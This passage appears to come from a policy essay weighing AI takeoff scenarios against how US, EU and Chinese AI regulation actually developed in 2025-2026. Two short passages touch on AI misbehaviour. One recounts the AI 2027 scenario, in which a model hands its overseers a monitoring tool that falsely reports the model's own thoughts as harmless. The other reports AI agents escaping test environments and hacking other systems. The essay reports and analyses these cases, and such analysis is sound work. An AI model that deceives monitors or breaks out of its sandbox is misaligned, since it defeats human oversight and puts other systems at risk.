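Makary resigned in May 2026. Two weeks later, Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reported that the voucher programme would stay. But the FDA has awarded no vouchers since he left, and in November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this, according to McGovern. Congress had not written the faster timetable into law, so it depended heavily on one official's support, and a company planning a drug for 2030 could not count on it.

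Stein thinks the two-month target is too short for a thorough review and called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". An AI that could read the whole application in an hour would address part of his objection, but the reviewers would then have to decide how much to trust its reading.

*AI 2027* gives an example of what could go wrong. Agent-5 gives the Oversight Committee a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. An agency that checked only the documents would approve the system. Clinical trials give some protection against this because doctors at many hospitals examine real patients, but someone still has to analyse their measurements honestly.

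The slowdown ending raises a related problem, because Safer-4 presumably helps invent the drugs that its copies then review at the FDA. If it is wrong about how a drug affects the liver, the copies will probably make the same mistake. The agency could reduce this risk by using another company's model and by having people review a random sample of applications in full. Both would take some time, but far less than a trial.

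### Permits and environmental reviews

AI could save a larger share of the time in procedures that consist mostly of paperwork. American environmental reviews are the clearest case. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and the final documents averaged more than 600 pages. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years and 150 pages, not counting appendices.

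Much of this work suits a language model. Officials have to search old reviews of similar projects, describe the site and the alternatives, and sort and answer public comments. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built a set of tools called PermitAI to help with these tasks. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles adopted software that checks house plans against building codes, so owners can correct mistakes before an official sees them.

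Suppose an environmental review takes 24 months, with six for wildlife surveys and public comment and 18 for writing, checking and waiting for other offices. If AI removed all 18, the review would take 75% less time, compared with a 12.5% saving from an instant review of rentosertib. These figures are invented, and the saving would be smaller if another office still worked at its old speed. The surveys would also remain, because a biologist counting nesting birds has to wait for spring.

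A government can also get fast reviews by demanding them. In May 2025 the Interior Department approved the reopening of a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day environmental review under new emergency procedures. An AI might do a careful review in that time, but people living near the mine would still have very little time to read it and look for errors. An AI-written review of several hundred pages would make this harder unless they had an AI of their own.

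### AI for objectors and litigants

The *Guardian* reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to use AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application. Planning lawyers worried that such tools would flood local councils with objections, some citing cases that didn't exist. The British government was also developing AI to help planners, so both sides may end up producing and reading far more text, which Curl and colleagues warn could happen in lawsuits.

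In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were copies of a few templates, which officials could group together. But an agency generally has to respond to every significant point, and AI can write thousands of comments that each raise a different one. The agency could use AI to draft replies, though officials would remain responsible for deciding which points had merit.

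Objectors also have an advantage in court because one serious mistake may be enough to send a permit back to the agency, so an applicant's AI has to find all such mistakes beforehand. Judges can reduce this advantage by tolerating small errors. In May 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on environmental reviews. That decision may speed up permits more than software that drafts them, because agencies write long reviews partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

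Drug companies face much less litigation of this kind. Few people can sue over an approval, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had not suffered the kind of harm that would let them sue. The neighbours of a planned robot factory can usually point to harm from noise, traffic or pollution. AI could therefore save the largest share of the time in the same procedures where opponents can make the most use of it. If they used it well, a government in a hurry might change the law to restrict who can sue, as Congress did for the Alaska pipeline.

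## What governments did with AI law in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the US government began to cut back the federal reviews that delay data centres and power plants, much as Aschenbrenner had wanted. It had far less success removing state laws on AI itself.

### Permits for data centres and power

The main measure on data centre construction is the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation says in a summary with the same title (2025) that the order covers data centres that cost more than $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, and others that officials select. Agencies have to offer these projects loans, grants and tax incentives, and use their existing powers to speed up permits, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President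 Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*.

The order leaves the National Environmental Policy Act in force but lets more data centres avoid detailed environmental review. It directs agencies to create more exclusions, which exempt classes of work that normally do little harm from this review. Agencies are also to presume that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review.

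Trump's order also revoked one that President Biden had signed in January 2025, which offered developers federal land too but required them to match their electricity use with new clean power. The day after Trump signed, the Department of Energy named four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge. These sites are the nearest American equivalent so far to the special zones in *AI 2027*, but the order doesn't suspend any labour, product or liability law there.

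Most data centres are built on private land, where a developer needs zoning approval from a city or county and a connection from a utility, and a federal order can't provide either. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, just before the order.

Weak enforcement can help a builder more than a new order. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at a data centre without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. Environmental lawyers photographed 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. The data centre operated without a waiver until that July, when the county health department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines.

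On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five energy determinations under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists them as covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, the grid and large-scale energy infrastructure. The determinations allow the Energy Department to use the part of the act that pays for new production. A month earlier, the department had gained authority to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*.

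The determinations contain waivers, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* describes, but they waive only the DPA's own conditions on spending, such as giving Congress notice. A power plant still needs the same environmental permits. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* advised companies that the determinations did not directly require them to do anything.

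The practical effect on data centres has probably been small. The construction magazine ENR reported that officials saw transformer shortages and long delivery times as limits on the grid's growth, and money can help with those only after someone builds more factories. The award the department announced in October went to oil refineries.

Fear of losing an AI race is also a doubtful explanation for the April measures. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), which covers the grid, rests on an energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. The April measures also cover coal and petroleum. An administration that wanted more fossil fuel might have done much the same without AI.

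### The attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn, supporters tried and failed to revive it through the annual defence bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which the state had already postponed once.

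An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. One of its arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law that restricted the sale of pork from other states' farms. The December order also directed officials drafting a federal bill not to preempt state laws on child safety or most state laws on data centre infrastructure, so a county could still refuse a data centre under the president's plan.

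States kept passing AI laws. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law about a week after Trump's order. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, so they are a fairly weak barrier, but they apply to the developers that the takeoff scenarios are about.

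In 2026, proposals to preempt state AI laws began to offer more in return. The White House published a framework for legislation that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, a bipartisan pair in the House released a draft that would preempt state laws for a much shorter period, three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would have barred only state laws aimed at developing AI models, and would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

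By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would override state laws, but would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed it, the United States would have something close to a licence for AI itself, which could be a stronger barrier than any the bill removed.

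None of these proposals appears to have become law. *AI 2027* portrays Congress as too slow and divided to restrain OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026, the real Congress was also too slow and divided to give AI companies the relief from state law that many of them had asked for.

### Waivers and sandboxes

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let an AI company ask the White House science office to have federal rules waived or modified for two years, with renewals for up to ten years in total. A regulatory sandbox normally lets a regulator test a product under supervision before deciding whether to change the rule for everyone. No general federal scheme like this appears to be in force.

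In January 2026, Utah announced that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the program excluded controlled substances.

This is a waiver in the strict sense, and it counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that medicine will be among the last fields to hand over authority. But the patients already had prescriptions from a doctor, and the early human checks fit the gradual expansion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The scheme is also limited to one state, which is far from a collapse of medical licensing.

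### Voluntary commitments at the White House

The federal government has relied mainly on promises from AI companies. An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to new frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential. In September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a confidential test has ever delayed a release.

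On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of all kinds. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

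The companies had until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. As of early December, the deadline had not passed and nobody could yet judge the quality of the audits.

The Accord lacks legal safeguards that financial auditing has. Companies pay their financial auditors too, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, but securities law makes it a crime to mislead them, and a public regulator inspects their work. Under a voluntary accord, a bad report wouldn't by itself stop a release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Even without legal force, a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might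 face a claim for deceiving its customers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of state compulsion began in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

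The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

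Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. He never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the legal answer would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities could help either side.

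Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures within a month of Trump's announcement. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had exceeded its authority under the procurement law it relied on. She rejected a broader claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using Claude, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

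The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the measure, noting that the country was in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found Hegseth's action reasonable and accepted his concern that a restricted AI might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

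The legal dispute continues, though the Pentagon has largely moved on. In May, it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). As of September, it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Lin noted that the government was meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos.

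Hegseth could do without Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had other suppliers. In *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, one project ends up far ahead of everyone else, and a defence secretary couldn't buy a similar model from a competitor. He would have much more reason to use the Defense Production Act. The dispute is good evidence that officials will threaten compulsion over a fairly small disagreement, but it doesn't show what they would do if they had no substitute.

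The case also counts against the footnote in *AI 2027* about slow courts, since a judge stopped most of the president's measures in under a month. The footnote is more accurate about deference, because the appeals court deferred a good deal to the Pentagon during a war. An AI company facing the same threat in 2028 could reasonably expect a quick hearing but not a particular result.

### Lawsuits and investigations

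Liability law grew more demanding without new AI legislation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

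The courts may reject these allegations, but the threat of damages can lead a company to change its product long before a verdict. Federal preemption might not help defendants much. The June draft in the House would have blocked state laws regulating the development of AI models, and a suit over misleading customers doesn't obviously depend on such a law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, changed direction more sharply. In December 2025 it cancelled a Biden-era order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. Ten months later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It then demanded testimony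 from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

The FTC needed no new power for this investigation. A lenient agency can become strict within a year under the same president and the same statute, so past leniency is a poor guide to future enforcement. The investigation could also be partly political, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, though the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI as well.

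### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act became stricter in one respect in 2026 and looser in another. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). These are probably the strongest powers any Western regulator has over AI models themselves.

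Their first use may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

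That argument matters for the fast scenarios because, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does its most dangerous work on models it hasn't released. If the exemption covers internal testing, the AI Act wouldn't apply to most of the takeoff, even if OpenBrain sold its older models in Europe. If it doesn't, the Commission could have some say over OpenBrain's work on unreleased models.

Most of the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and partly to make Europe more competitive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. Narayanan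 and Kapoor used these rules as an example of how law slows AI in risky fields, so the delay weakens their case, although the rules are still law.

China has a legal barrier that the United States lacks. Since 2023, companies have had to put most public chatbots through a security assessment and register them before launch. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. On 3 November 2026, the country's planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). These standards are still a plan, and they would add little to the registration rule if companies could ignore them.

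In 2026 the United States loosened its controls on selling some advanced AI chips to China, which would be surprising if fear of a rival were driving American policy. In January the US Commerce Department began reviewing export applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026).

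### Whether building rules loosened while the others held

The record fits that description only roughly:

| Kind of rule | What loosened | What held or grew stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Federal environmental reviews of data centres | Local zoning and permits |
| AI models | Nothing major; preemption not enacted | Laws in California and New York; EU enforcement powers |
| High-stakes use | EU high-risk rules postponed; Utah's prescription scheme | Most professional licences and product approvals |
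| Liability and enforcement | The FTC's order against Rytr | Suits by nine states; FTC demands; EU inquiries |
| Exports | US sales of advanced chips to China | China's draft controls on AI technology |

Liability and enforcement tightened most clearly, mainly because people said a product had hurt them. Building rules loosened most at the federal level, where the companies, the energy industry and the president all wanted looser rules. The record on high-stakes use is mixed. Europe's postponement is the best evidence that competition can delay a safety rule without a war or a takeoff, though delaying a rule before it takes effect is politically much easier than removing one that already protects people.

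Governments rarely granted formal waivers from AI laws. They mostly loosened the laws by narrowing them, postponing them or enforcing them weakly.

### How the accounts compare with events

In its account of early 2027, *AI 2027* expects the White House to help OpenBrain by cutting red tape and preempting state laws. The administration tried both well before then, so the scenario was right about the administration's aims. It was less accurate about the results, because the Senate and the states stopped most of the preemption. The scenario also has China nationalizing AI research in mid-2026, but China's leading models still came from competing companies late that year. The scenario's special zones don't appear until 2028, so it is too early to count that prediction as wrong.

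*Situational Awareness* predicted policy on permits well but the relationship between the state and the laboratories poorly. Aschenbrenner expected officials to bring the companies into one project. In 2026 the Pentagon instead signed up eight suppliers and tried to exclude one of the strongest. Convergence Analysis, which describes a range of gradual controls, comes closer to what happened, but few of its precedents involve a government punishing a company for refusing a contract.

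Almost nothing in Plan A can be tested before 2029. Its story does include a weak federal transparency law in 2027, and California and New York have already passed similar laws. The Senate draft is a more interesting match because a federal power to block models would give the next president some of the legal authority the plan needs.

Events in 2025 and 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Law continued to apply to high-risk uses, and courts and attorneys general held companies responsible for harm. The European delay and Utah's scheme are the main evidence against their view. Their claim that countries wouldn't race to lower safety standards for civilian AI has mostly held, but it hasn't been tested much yet.

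### Why these years are weak evidence about a takeoff

In all four accounts, ordinary politics continues until AI becomes much more powerful, so events in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for choosing between them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader initially considers the views of law in *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* equally likely to be right, and thinks the record so far had a 60% chance of occurring under the first and a 75% chance under the second. The probability of the second view would rise only from 50% to 56%. Events during a takeoff could be much stronger evidence. If governments opened zones free of most rules in 2028, and the reader had given that an 80% chance under the first view and 10% under the second, that event alone would raise the probability of the first from 50% to 89%.

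A government that made a factory wait a year in 2026 also lost far fewer jobs and much less tax revenue than it would if robot industry were doubling every year. Officials who kept their rules in 2026 might not keep them when the losses were that large. But the public would be facing a far more frightening technology, and might insist on stricter rules.

Partial measures can be a poor guide to what comes next. A forecaster who extrapolated from the partial cuts in American car production in 1941 would have expected further partial cuts, not the complete stop that followed Pearl Harbor.

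The American evidence also comes almost entirely from one administration, with its own views on energy, state power and Anthropic. Its record is somewhat relevant to *AI 2027*, because the same administration would decide on special zones in 2028 if the president serves a full term. Plan A starts in 2029, under a successor whose views on AI law are still unknown.
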